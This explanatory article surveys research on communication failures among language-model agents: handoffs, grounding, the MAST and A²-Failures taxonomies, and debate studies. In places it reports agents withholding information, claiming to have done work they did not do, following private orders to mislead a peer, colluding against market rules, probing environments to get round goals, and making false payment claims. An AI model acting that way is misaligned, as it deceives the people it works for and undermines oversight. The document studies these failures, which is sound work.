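# Misunderstanding between language-model agents that communicate in natural language

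## How do language-model agents talk to each other, and what can go wrong?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next token across a vast quantity of text, which gives it most of its vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge. In post-training, they adjust the network further, using worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, or reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that reach a set goal), until it follows instructions and uses software tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a model often needs a phase of post-training before it works well as an agent.

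An agent is a language model that a developer has given instructions, a context and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. The context is all the text the model has to go on at a given moment: its instructions, the messages so far and the results of its tool calls. The tools might be a web search, a database connection or a program that runs code. The model writes a request to use a tool, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A trace is the full record of one such run. Verbs like "plan" and "understand" are hard to avoid here, but Reid and colleagues caution that an agent "plans" only in the sense that it produces output that would count as planning in a person, which leaves open what goes on inside the network.

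### Orchestrators and workers

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and exchange messages. Often one agent, the orchestrator (also "lead agent", "planner" or "manager"), assigns parts of the task to workers, or subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this arrangement in the research feature of the Claude models. When a user asks a question, the lead agent draws up a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software cuts the context off beyond 200,000 tokens. It then writes a task description for each subagent. The subagents search the web separately, each in its own context, and send back their findings as text. The lead agent reads these and either sends out more subagents or moves on to the answer. While the subagents work, the lead agent waits and cannot steer them, and the subagents cannot coordinate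 with each other.

Developers put up with this arrangement because it keeps irrelevant material out of a model's context, where it can make the output worse. A worker can read two thousand tokens of order history and return the fifty that matter. Workers can also run in parallel and carry specialised tools. Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, using its models of mid-2025. However, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens for an equivalent task. The company has also seen teams spend months on elaborate systems, then find that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. When teams divided software work by role, into planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, the agents played a "telephone game" in which each exchange lost some of the content.

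A handoff is the message or document that one agent uses to pass work to another that has not seen the earlier context. Anthropic's first handoffs were very short. Its lead agent would tell subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage". This instruction was broad enough that one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

### What the receiver can see

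According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent starts with a fresh context unless the developer or the model chooses otherwise. It has its own instructions and tools but sees none of the parent agent's conversation. The parent sends it a single string of text, which must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. Only the subagent's final message returns to the parent, which may shorten it before the user sees it. Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, has the same design. When Nikolay_Kolev complained on Cursor's forum, in *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a reply said that the parent has to write up the context because the subagent has no access to the user's message or the parent's earlier steps.

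Some systems share more context between agents. Anthropic's software also offers a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes a manager that calls specialists as tools and keeps control of the reply from a "handoff", in which a specialist takes over the conversation. In Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent that takes over sees the full message history by default, except for the system messages, which contain each agent's standing instructions. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* explains that these are left out because one agent's instructions easily confuse another. So a receiver that can reread the whole discussion may still lack the instructions that shaped what the sender wrote.

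The gap between the information two agents have is widest when they work for different principals, the people or organisations they act for. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) ran agents in sealed environments with private files. Some agents asked a peer to analyse documents that only the asker had. One peer replied that it did not have the contract and that the file was probably on the asker's own machine. Others filled in the missing information with assumptions and did not mention that anything was missing.

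### Why the messages are in plain language

Earlier software agents exchanged messages in formal languages such as KQML, which defined the meaning of each type of message. Agents that run on language models mostly write to each other in English or another human language. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes the interfaces simple to build and lets people read the exchange, find faults in it and step in. Language models also already take in and produce text, so two agents from different developers can start exchanging messages without first agreeing on a format.

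Zhou and colleagues think it is a mistake for agents to communicate in natural language by default. They argue that a model's internal state is a point in a continuous space of very many dimensions, which the model must map onto a short string of tokens to write a message. Many different states yield the same string, so a receiver that tries to work back from the words will almost always arrive at a different state from the sender's. These differences add up over many rounds.

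A language-model agent cannot recover another agent's internal state from a sentence, just as people cannot recover one another's mental states. But a worker agent doesn't need the planner's internal state, only the task. Only experiments can show whether the planner loses enough information in putting its state into words to change the task.

### From intended task to action

Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, describe a handoff as a chain with four links:

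intended task → message → reconstructed task → action

The sender has a task in mind, based on the information it can see, and describes it in a message. The receiver infers the task from the message and acts on that inference. Since one task can be described in several ways, the receiver has read the message correctly if the task it infers is equivalent to the intended one. Otherwise, an interpretation failure has occurred. An execution failure occurs when the action scores below a pass mark, whether or not the receiver understood the message.

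A receiver may understand a task but lack the skill to do it, or may misread the task and still pass the check by luck. Yang and colleagues distinguish misreading from lack of skill because a sender can often fix a misreading by rewording the message, but rewording does little for a receiver that cannot do the work. In their hospital triage example, one model takes "prioritise urgent cases" to mean the most severe symptoms and another takes it to mean the cases in which time matters most. In their experiments, some models misread identical messages several times as often as others.

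### The old customer records: an invented example

The following case is invented. A retailer runs a planner and a worker. A manager has asked the planner to bring down the cost of the customer database before the next monthly bill. Earlier in that conversation the planner has read a query result, which shows that 40,000 customers have placed no order in the past five years, and an email from the company's lawyers, who have put the records of 300 of those customers on legal hold. (A legal hold is an instruction to keep records exactly as they are because a court case may need them.) The planner now writes to the worker, which has access to the database and has seen none of this:

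> Archive the old customer records soon; they are probably no longer needed.

The planner intends the task to be moving 39,700 records to cheaper storage, where staff can still fetch them, before the bill is due, but its sentence could also be read in many other ways.

| Word | What the planner means | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| archive | move to cheaper storage, still retrievable | copy to a file and delete from the live database; mark as inactive and leave in place |
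| old | no order in five years | account opened long ago, though the customer still buys; record in the format of the company's previous system |
| soon | before this month's bill | at once, ahead of other work; whenever the database is next idle |
| probably | some doubt, hence the retrievable storage | near-certainty, so deletion does no harm; an open question that the worker should check first |

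Four words with three readings each make 81 combinations, and the planner means one of them. Many of the others are harmless, such as one where the worker does on Tuesday what the planner wanted by Friday. But one misreading can make another more likely. A worker that takes "probably no longer needed" as near-certainty has more reason to take "archive" as permission to delete. The worker doesn't learn about the legal hold from any of the 81 combinations.

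### Four faults

If the worker copies the records to a file and deletes them from the live database, it has misread the message, but only because the planner meant something else; the words themselves allow that reading. Reid and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case during a power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is now "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal, and the surge in demand makes the substation fail again.

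The planner never told the worker about the legal hold. By the definition of Yang and colleagues, this is also an interpretation failure, because the worker reconstructs a task that differs from the intended one, but here the fault arose when the planner left the hold out of its message. No reader could have recovered the hold from the planner's sentence, so the planner has to add that fact rather than reword what it wrote. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw the same problem in their traces, where agents that delegated work dropped or altered conditions such as price ceilings and approval requirements. The receiver may also hide the omission, since Reid and colleagues warn that a language model that gets an ambiguous instruction may simply make up the missing details.

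An agent can also ignore a message that arrives complete. The planner might add "leave out the 300 customers on the attached list", and the worker might then write a database query that doesn't exclude them. Or the worker might ask whether to skip some records that carry a legal flag, and the planner might mark the job as finished without answering. In the runs of Shekkizhar and colleagues, lead agents routinely submitted their final document before the peers they had contacted had replied.

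Finally, the worker may understand the message but carry it out incorrectly. For example, it might restate the task correctly, including the exclusion, but then compare the list of 300 with the wrong database column and so exclude nobody.

These failures are hard to tell apart by their results. Suppose the 300 held records have disappeared from the live database. The planner may not have mentioned the hold, or the worker may have taken "on hold" to mean customers with a suspended account, overlooked the sentence, or written the query incorrectly. Someone who inspects only the database can't tell which of these happened. The trace shows whether the hold was in the message and whether the query was faulty, but how the worker read the message often has to be inferred, because agents aren't required to write out the task as they understood it.

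### Common ground and grounding

People face the same difficulties. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a conversation share and know that they share. Language constantly depends on it. *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives pronouns as the simplest case, since "She did it" makes little sense until the parties have settled who "she" is and what "it" was. The planner's phrase "the old customer records" likewise presupposes that both agents can pick out the same set of records. Although both models were trained on text that included thousands of customer databases, only the planner has seen this query result and this email.

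Grounding means establishing that a message has been understood, which adds it to the common ground. Clark and Brennan analyse a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and he says "yeah" before she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he has not asked his question until she shows that she has understood it. A contribution therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, one party offers an utterance, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. The listener may have missed the utterance, noticed it without catching the words, caught the words without the meaning, or understood it. The parties aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This is a lower bar than the identical internal states that Zhou and colleagues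 ask for, and it rises with the stakes, so it is high for archiving under a legal hold.

Clark and Brennan argue that the absence of complaint is weak evidence of understanding, and that people look for positive signs. Three common ones are acknowledgements such as "uh huh", an appropriate next turn, and continued attention. Which signs are easy to give depends on the medium. Face to face, two people share their surroundings and can nod, frown or interrupt in the middle of a word. Letters and email allow none of that, but the writer can revise a message before sending it and the reader can reread it. A handoff between agents is much like a letter to a stranger.

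The worker usually sends one reply, at the end of the job. The reply "Done, I have archived the old customer records" fits every reading in the table, because it only repeats the planner's own words. It therefore doesn't show that the worker understood, though between people an appropriate reply is ordinarily excellent evidence of understanding. Exact repetition works for a telephone number. Clark and Brennan report that Clark and Schaefer (1987) found callers to British directory enquiries repeating the number back more than 70% of the time. For an expression that could refer to more than one thing, people tend to offer their own description and wait for a yes. If the worker had written "I will move 40,000 customers with no order in five years to cheaper storage and delete nothing" before it changed anything, the planner would have had a figure to check, and that figure is 300 too high.

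## How often do agents fail because of what they say to each other?

The planner and its customer records were invented, so they cannot show how common such faults are. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known attempt to count them in real runs. The group collected traces from seven multi-agent systems and sorted what went wrong into 14 failure modes, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The systems failed between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the system and the test.

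Two of the seven, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. HyperAgent repairs faults in existing code, and AG2's MathChat solves mathematics problems. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. The last set of traces comes from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps in which a supervisor agent directs one agent per app. The models behind them included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all from early 2025 or before. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages below apply to older agents.

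### How the Berkeley group built MAST

Six expert annotators read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers start without fixed categories, take notes on what they see, and keep comparing and regrouping those notes until new material adds no new categories.

Categories that make sense to the people who wrote them may be useless to anyone else, so the group checked whether annotators working separately would apply the same labels. Three annotators labelled 15 traces over three rounds. After each round they discussed their disagreements and rewrote, merged or dropped definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. If two annotators agree on a share *p* of their decisions and would agree on a share *e* by chance alone, then

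κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The annotators reached 0.88.

The 1,642 traces were too many and too long to read by hand, so Cemri and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o1, for most of the labelling. They gave it the definitions and some worked examples, then compared its labels with the experts'. The model agreed with the experts on 94% of decisions, for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which works out to about 74% here. Chance agreement is high because most of the 14 modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who usually answer "absent" will usually agree.

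Both kappas are good by the usual standards, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The 0.88 measures agreement among people who had helped write the definitions and had argued over them, and it covers fewer than 1% of the traces in the final dataset. Annotators of a later taxonomy, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), started at only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. If the language model gets 6% of decisions wrong, with 14 decisions per trace, it makes close to one mistake per trace. Those mistakes matter little for the count of a common mode, but they could badly distort the count of one that makes up less than 1% of all labels.

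### The fourteen modes

The shares below are those of the paper's third version. Earlier versions give different ones, which still circulate.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeys task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys role specification | An agent steps outside its role, for example by taking a decision that belongs to another | 1.5% |
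| | Step repetition | An agent redoes work that is already complete | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of the context and the agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents carry on after they should have stopped | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.35%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again without good reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
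| | Fails to ask for clarification | An agent has unclear or incomplete information and goes ahead on an assumption | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task's objective | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent has information that would affect another agent's decisions and does not share it | 0.85% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it, or barely considers it | 1.9% |
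| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The agents stop before they have met the objective | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and passes something faulty | 9.1% |

The three categories add up to 100.05%, with the excess due to rounding, so the percentages are shares of labels, not of runs. One run can carry several labels. The 6.8% figure therefore means that about one label in fifteen was a failure to ask, not that agents failed to ask in 6.8% of runs or that 6.8% of failed runs failed for that reason.

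The number of failure modes per run depends heavily on the model. In a December 2025 blog post written with IBM Research, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied MAST to runs on ITBench, a set of IT-operations tasks such as diagnosing an outage. Runs with Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes, while runs with the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3, often because one small mismatch between reasoning and action set off others.

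### About a tenth of the labels

In three of the 14 failure modes, an agent fails to ask for information, ignores another agent's input or withholds information. These modes account for 6.8%, 1.9% and 0.85% of labels respectively, or 9.55% in total. They make up less than a third of the labels in the category with "inter-agent" in its name.

Most of the other failures in that category needn't involve a second agent. The largest mode, reasoning-action mismatch, is a gap between what an agent concludes and what it then does. A lone agent can also drift off its task as easily as a group can. A generous count that treats every derailment and conversation reset as a breakdown in communication raises the total to only 19.15%.

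Ishfaq and Melo (2026) found similar evidence when they re-read the same dataset in *ToMAS*. Of the 423 traces they examined that carried at least one inter-agent label, 258 came from AG2's mathematics runs, which pair an assistant with a proxy that only executes code. The proxy has no beliefs to misjudge and no task of its own to misunderstand, so they attribute the trouble in those runs to the protocol between a solver and its tool. Their study is a small pilot, and the 423 traces are only part of the dataset, but it shows that the category's name fits its contents only loosely. In a December 2025 post, the Berkeley group widened its own description of the category to cover how agents talk "to each other or the environment".

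A tenth may also be too low, because MAST has no mode for a receiver that misreads a message. Suppose the worker from the invented example takes "archive" to mean "copy and delete" and acts on that without asking. An annotator could call this a failure to ask for clarification, because the word was ambiguous. They could also call it disobeying the task specification, because the planner wanted the records kept, or perhaps task derailment. Each of these labels also covers quite different faults, so the misreading would not be counted separately. Some of the 11.8% for disobeyed task specifications may well come from agents that did what they took the specification to mean.

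The one-tenth figure is best read as the share of labels that explicitly concern communication. The share of failures that begin in a message could be higher or lower, and we can't tell which from MAST's labels.

### The phone agent that knew the username format

The clearest example that Cemri and colleagues give comes from AppWorld. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in to the phone app with an email address as the username. The phone agent read the app's documentation and found that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway without telling the supervisor, and the login failed. The supervisor did not ask for the correct format, and the task failed after several rounds of retries.

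A single sentence from either agent would have saved the run, but the failure fits at least three labels. The phone agent withheld information, and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification. The phone agent also worked out the right format but used the wrong one, which is a mismatch between reasoning and action. Only the first two labels are about communication, so if each run gets one label, whether this run counts as a communication failure depends on which label is chosen.

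Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that, as with the lost legal-hold records, an agent may act without a fact because nobody sent it, because the agent ignored it, or because the software cut it out of the context. Annotators therefore have to label a failure by reconstructing what happened earlier in a very long trace, and their reconstructions can differ even when the behaviour is the same. In the paper's appendix, worked examples of near-identical behaviour have different labels.

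The label needs to be right because different failures need different repairs. A developer who sees "information withholding" will change the sender's instructions. If the label should have been "loss of conversation history", no instruction to the sender will help, and the developer should look at how the software trims the context. When the labelling model confuses these failures, the totals may still look reasonable even though a particular developer gets the wrong advice.

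The labels record errors during a run, but they don't establish whether those errors made it fail. In Cemri and colleagues' data, the failure modes appear in successful runs as well as failed ones. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) searched 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from the Berkeley dataset, for local errors that did not individually decide the outcome. They found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. An agent can ignore a colleague's message and still finish the job, because the message was unimportant or because another agent repaired the damage.

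### What changed when the group repaired ChatDev

Researchers can test what made a run fail by fixing the suspected fault and running the system again. The Berkeley group tried this on ChatDev, using GPT-4o throughout. They tested the system on 32 tasks, each of which required it to write a small working program, such as a game, from a short description.

Cemri and colleagues first changed ChatDev's prompts. In the original system, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended its discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the requirements. The new prompts let only the senior agent in a pair end a conversation, and they told the agents that check the code to look for edge cases specific to the task. ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, a gain of 9.4 percentage points, which they report as "+9.4%".

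Their other intervention changed the order of work. ChatDev normally runs through its phases once, from design to testing. In the modified version, the agents could repeat the phases until the chief technology officer confirmed that the code had satisfied every review, or until they reached a limit on the number of rounds. Success rose to 40.6%, 15.6 points above the original. The main text attributes this gain to a added step that verifies the high-level objective, while the appendix attributes it to a new topology, meaning a new pattern of who works after whom. The change was probably both, so the result doesn't show whether checking or repetition caused the gain.

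These percentages come from only 32 tasks, of which the original ChatDev solved 8, the version with new prompts solved 11, and the version with the new order of work solved 13. Even if the new order of work still solved every task that the original had solved, chance alone would make all five changes go in the same direction one time in sixteen. On HumanEval, a standard test of short programming exercises, the gains are much smaller, from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and 91.5% with the new order of work. ChatDev had much less room to improve there, so these results don't contradict the larger gains, but they suggest that the gains depend on the kind of task.

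The prompt result also shows that a fault's share of the labels poorly predicts how much fixing it helps. Disobeyed roles make up only 1.5% of labels, near the bottom of the table. But with prompts meant largely to enforce the roles, ChatDev completed three more of the 32 tasks, an increase of more than a third. A rare fault may do a lot of damage when it happens early, as when the agents end the discussion of the requirements too soon. The prompts also changed how work was checked, so the gain can't be attributed to the roles alone.

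### MetaGPT and ChatDev compared

ChatDev and MetaGPT both build software with agents in company roles, and Cemri and colleagues ran both with GPT-4o on the same kind of programming task. MetaGPT had roughly 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the system-design and inter-agent categories, but about one and a half times as many in task verification. Cemri and colleagues attribute ChatDev's advantage in verification to its separate testing and review phases. Even with those phases, ChatDev released a faulty chess program in one run because its agents checked little more than whether it compiled and never tested it against the rules of chess.

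ChatDev has two roles talk until they agree. In MetaGPT, each role receives documents of a set kind, such as a list of requirements or a design, and produces the next one. MetaGPT, whose messages are more structured, appears to have had far fewer inter-agent failures.

The documents alone may not explain the difference, because the systems also differ in their prompts, roles and number of turns. A system whose agents seldom converse also has fewer chances to reset a conversation or ignore a reply. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applied MAST to its own failed runs, makes the more general point that several inter-agent failure modes can occur only where agents communicate, so a comparison of failure profiles has to account for how much the agents communicate.

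### Would a better protocol be enough?

Cemri and colleagues argue that better communication protocols will often not be enough to fix failures in the inter-agent category. Standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for messages between agents from different developers, make formats uniform. But the agents in the traces belonged to the same system and could already read each other's messages, and they still failed. Cemri and colleagues attribute these failures to a collapse of "theory of mind", the capacity to work out what another party knows and needs to know, and think the fix will probably involve training models for it.

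The argument is reasonable, since a uniform format cannot supply a fact that the sender never thought to include, and the phone agent's silence had nothing to do with formatting. But no experiment in the paper tests a communication protocol. The ChatDev interventions changed who could end a conversation, what the checkers looked for and when the process stopped, while the agents kept writing to each other in free text. The group's later work does not test one either. In a November 2025 post, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe using MAST's labels to improve another system. They replaced a redundant agent with one the system lacked and gave the agents memory, and they report a 53% gain in performance with the model unchanged.

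HyperAgent offers the closest thing to direct evidence on whether a fixed message format stops agents from withholding information. Its agents write to each other in a format with two fields, one for context and one for the request, yet the paper's examples include HyperAgent runs in which an agent withheld information that another needed. Both fields accept any text, so an agent can fill them in and still leave out the one fact that matters. A stricter format could require an entry for, say, the type of username an app accepts, and the phone agent might have filled that in correctly. HyperAgent's failures are evidence against formats as loose as its own, but little evidence against stricter ones.

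The paper does recommend standardised communication as one of its structural remedies for inter-agent failures, because unstructured text is ambiguous and messages with defined intentions and parameters can be checked automatically. This is consistent with saying that protocols will not suffice, but it leaves open how much they would help, which a developer deciding what to work on would want to know.

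The theory-of-mind explanation has had one early test. Ishfaq and Melo searched 242 traces with inter-agent labels, this time excluding the AG2 runs, for cases where an agent had plainly misjudged what a partner knew, believed or was meant to do. They wanted to turn these cases into test questions, so each trace had to contain enough evidence to determine what the agent should have done instead. Only 39 traces, or 16%, gave a clear case. In one, from AppWorld, a Spotify agent needed an access token and the supervisor kept referring to passwords. Many of the other traces contained loops of repeated questions and answers, agents echoing their own prompts, or conflicts in the system's settings. Because the criteria were strict, 16% is not an estimate of how often theory of mind fails, but the result falls far short of showing that such lapses explain the whole category.

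A direct test of the claim about protocols would keep the agents, model and tasks the same and change only the form of the messages, from free text to required fields. The paper's closest comparison is MetaGPT against ChatDev. The result leans towards structured messages, but it is confounded.

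## What do later studies of agent failures add?

In the runs behind MAST, every agent on a team worked for the same user, and developers have since replaced the models used. Two studies from October 2026 tested different setups. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave their agents separate principals and private files, and used recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied weaker models that debate a question until they agree.

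### Agents with separate principals

Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Nearly half of the scenarios are legal jobs in which a lead agent and a few specialists each hold some of the documents. The rest involve areas such as customer records, data requests, software releases, security incidents, marketplaces and contract negotiations. The agents share a goal in some scenarios, while in others a buyer bargains with a seller, or one agent has private orders to cover something up.

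Every agent runs in its own sealed container with its own files, credentials and network access. It can look up the other agents in a directory, send them messages and wait for replies, and the lead can also submit the finished work. A harness is the program that gives a model its context and carries out its tool calls. The study ran Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in OpenAI's Codex, and Grok 4.6 in Cursor.

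The software logged what each agent did in its container, so Shekkizhar and colleagues could check whether agents told each other the truth, for example when one wrote that it had no access to a file. They scored the finished work separately from each agent's conduct in its messages. Like the Berkeley group, they built their categories with grounded theory, but analysis agents did much of the tagging and people checked as much of it as they could. The resulting taxonomy, A²-Failures, has 20 failure modes in four categories. Shekkizhar and colleagues also matched each mode to its closest counterpart in MAST.

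| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Nearest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | Silent lead | The lead never contacts a listed agent that holds material the task needs | Fails to ask for clarification |
| | Wording-driven discovery | An agent contacts a peer only when the task text names what the peer holds | None |
| | Undiscovered capability | An agent fails with one tool and concludes that it lacks an ability it has | None |
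| | Delegation without integration | An agent gets a peer's answer and does not use it | Ignores another agent's input |
| | Scope distortion | An agent drops, changes or widens a condition when it delegates | Disobeys task specification |
| Grounding and consistency | Misdirected request | An agent asks a peer to analyse material that only the asker holds | Fails to ask for clarification |
| | Filing with a request outstanding | The lead submits its work before a peer has replied | Premature termination |
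| | Confident false missing | An agent calls a document unavailable although a peer it never contacted holds it | None |
| | Inconsistent cross-party record | Two parties file records that disagree where they have to agree | None |
| | Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace an action back to the instruction that authorised it | None |
| Verification | No re-check | An agent never goes back to a source, or asks again, to test a peer's claim | No or incomplete verification |
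| | Filing on unchecked corroboration | An agent treats a peer's report of evidence as the evidence itself | No or incomplete verification |
| | Detection without consequence | An agent sees a contradiction and acts as if it had not | Incorrect verification |
| | Undrawn conclusion | An agent's own records contain a contradiction that it never puts together | Reasoning-action mismatch |
| Conduct and fidelity | Asserted capability | An agent claims to have done something it did not do | Reasoning-action mismatch |
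| | Private state in the conversation | An agent reveals what its principal would keep private | Information withholding |
| | Instruction over evidence | An agent follows a private order after contrary evidence has arrived | Disobeys task specification |
| | Collusion against the mechanism | Agents cooperate to defeat the rules of, say, a market | None |
| | Environment probing | An agent hunts for a way round a goal it cannot reach legitimately | Disobeys role specification |
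| | Temporal-validity failure | An agent acts on an approval or policy outside the period when it applies | None |

The closest, though approximate, match for scope distortion in MAST is "disobeys task specification", which MAST classifies under system design. A price ceiling that disappears from a delegated message would therefore not count towards the tenth of MAST's labels that concern communication, which suggests that this figure understates communication's share.

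The other failure is withholding information, which becomes a duty when agents have different principals. In one lease negotiation, a seller's agent confirmed the agreed terms and, in the same message, disclosed its $350,000 reservation price (the lowest it would accept), which it had been instructed to keep secret. The two sides filed matching contracts, and the run got full marks for its outcome.

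### Documents one message away

The wording of the task largely determined whether a lead agent contacted its peers. In the legal scenarios, Shekkizhar and colleagues varied whether the assignment identified the peer that held a missing document. Leads tended to write to that peer when it was identified, but otherwise they often wrote to nobody, although the directory listed the agents who could have helped. One Claude lead had to draft a litigation hold notice, which tells people to keep records for a court case. It contacted none of its four peers, reasoning that they had "no role in this deliverable". Codex leads sent no messages in 46 runs, and none of them mentioned the listed agents.

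A lead that never asks its peers for missing information may then report it as missing from the case altogether. In an antitrust comparison, a Codex lead listed an expert's report and a file of sales data as "not reviewed because not provided", though two of its peers had them. In a zoning review, a Claude lead noted that nobody had supplied the text of the local rules and relied on another document's account of them, though the only other agent in the run had the text. A client has little reason to doubt such a memo, and Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outsider can't tell a mistaken "not provided" from a deliberate lie without the logs.

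The models were able to ask for missing files. One Codex lead found four of the eight documents it expected, asked a peer whether it had the others, and requested their filenames. But when a lead did not ask, the scores showed little sign of a problem. The antitrust run scored 0.75 and the zoning run 0.91, because graders marked the final document against a checklist, and a long, competent draft can satisfy most of a checklist without the other agents' files.

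Conditions also got lost when agents did communicate. In one customer case, the legal specialist sent the coordinator an approval that limited price protection to 12 months and set a 7% renewal cap. The coordinator never forwarded it to the agent that owned the customer's record, and the final record did not apply the limits.

### No agent went back to the source

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no trace in which an agent refetched a document or queried a source again to check a peer's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, and some compared a peer's statement with records they already had.

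The harm was clearest in a task that asked who had won the 2026 World Cup final, which was played after the models' training data ended. In one run, only a Cursor agent could reach the web. When the container blocked its built-in browsing tool, it didn't try an ordinary command-line request and reported that it couldn't look anything up, and the team scored zero. In another run, a Codex agent with the same access used the command line and reported that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0.

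The zero count is strong evidence that such checks are rare, but the set-up made them harder because an agent in a sealed container often cannot reach its peer's source and can only ask the peer again. The finding also depends on automated tagging, which Shekkizhar and colleagues admit may have missed cases.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counted 137 false claims about payments that agents made to each other in a simulated market. The agent making each claim could have checked it in a ledger, and in 73% of cases it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. These were failures by speakers rather than listeners, but they suggest that giving agents a way to check a claim does not lead them to use it.

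Even when an agent noticed a contradiction, the outcome often stayed the same. In a security incident, a lead with orders to mislead isolated a machine called vpn-gw-1. The analyst agent replied that its own log showed the break-in on vpn-gw-2 and asked the lead to isolate that machine instead, but the lead refused. In its final report, the analyst named vpn-gw-2 in the text but entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the contained host. Shekkizhar and colleagues count this as a detected error that had no effect. The analyst may have taken the field to mean the machine the lead had isolated, rather than the one it should have isolated.

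A²-Failures doesn't report how often each of its 20 failure modes occurs. Each model ran in a harness that suited it, so the effects of model and harness can't be fully separated, and Shekkizhar and colleagues limit their claims to which failures occur.

### Debates that end in the wrong answer

Pitre and colleagues do give rates, but for a different kind of exchange, in which agents debate the answer to a question. Typically three, five or seven agents first answer separately. In later rounds, each agent reads the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and may change its mind. The debate ends when they agree or, after at most five rounds, when a moderator picks an answer. The questions came from eight datasets covering medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. The agents ran on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, ranging from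 Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each one and proposed three to eight labels for what had gone wrong. The researchers, with further help from models, sorted the labels into six categories. A debate can have labels from several categories. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's published counts.

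| Category | What goes wrong | Share of failed debates | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | The group fails to repair an error or keep a better answer | 94.9% | 33.8% |
| Consensus and decision | The group agrees too early, drifts, or settles on an answer badly | 83.4% | 27.5% |
| Coordination | The moderator, the roles or the debate's structure cause or worsen the failure | 53.0% | 12.3% |
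| Tools and evidence | Agents don't find, share or correctly read evidence | 44.5% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning and task understanding | An agent misreads the question or reasons badly | 43.3% | 11.9% |
| Communication | Agents don't exchange or challenge each other's reasoning properly | 14.2% | 3.2% |

The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a group that debates for several rounds and reaches a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to repair an error.

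The label closest to an interpretation failure, "interpretation mismatch between agents", appears in only 98 debates, or 3.1%. This low rate is weak evidence about handoffs, because every debater works from the same question and can read the others' reasoning in full. Misreadings and omissions are therefore much less likely than when a worker receives a one-line instruction.

### Errors in successful debates

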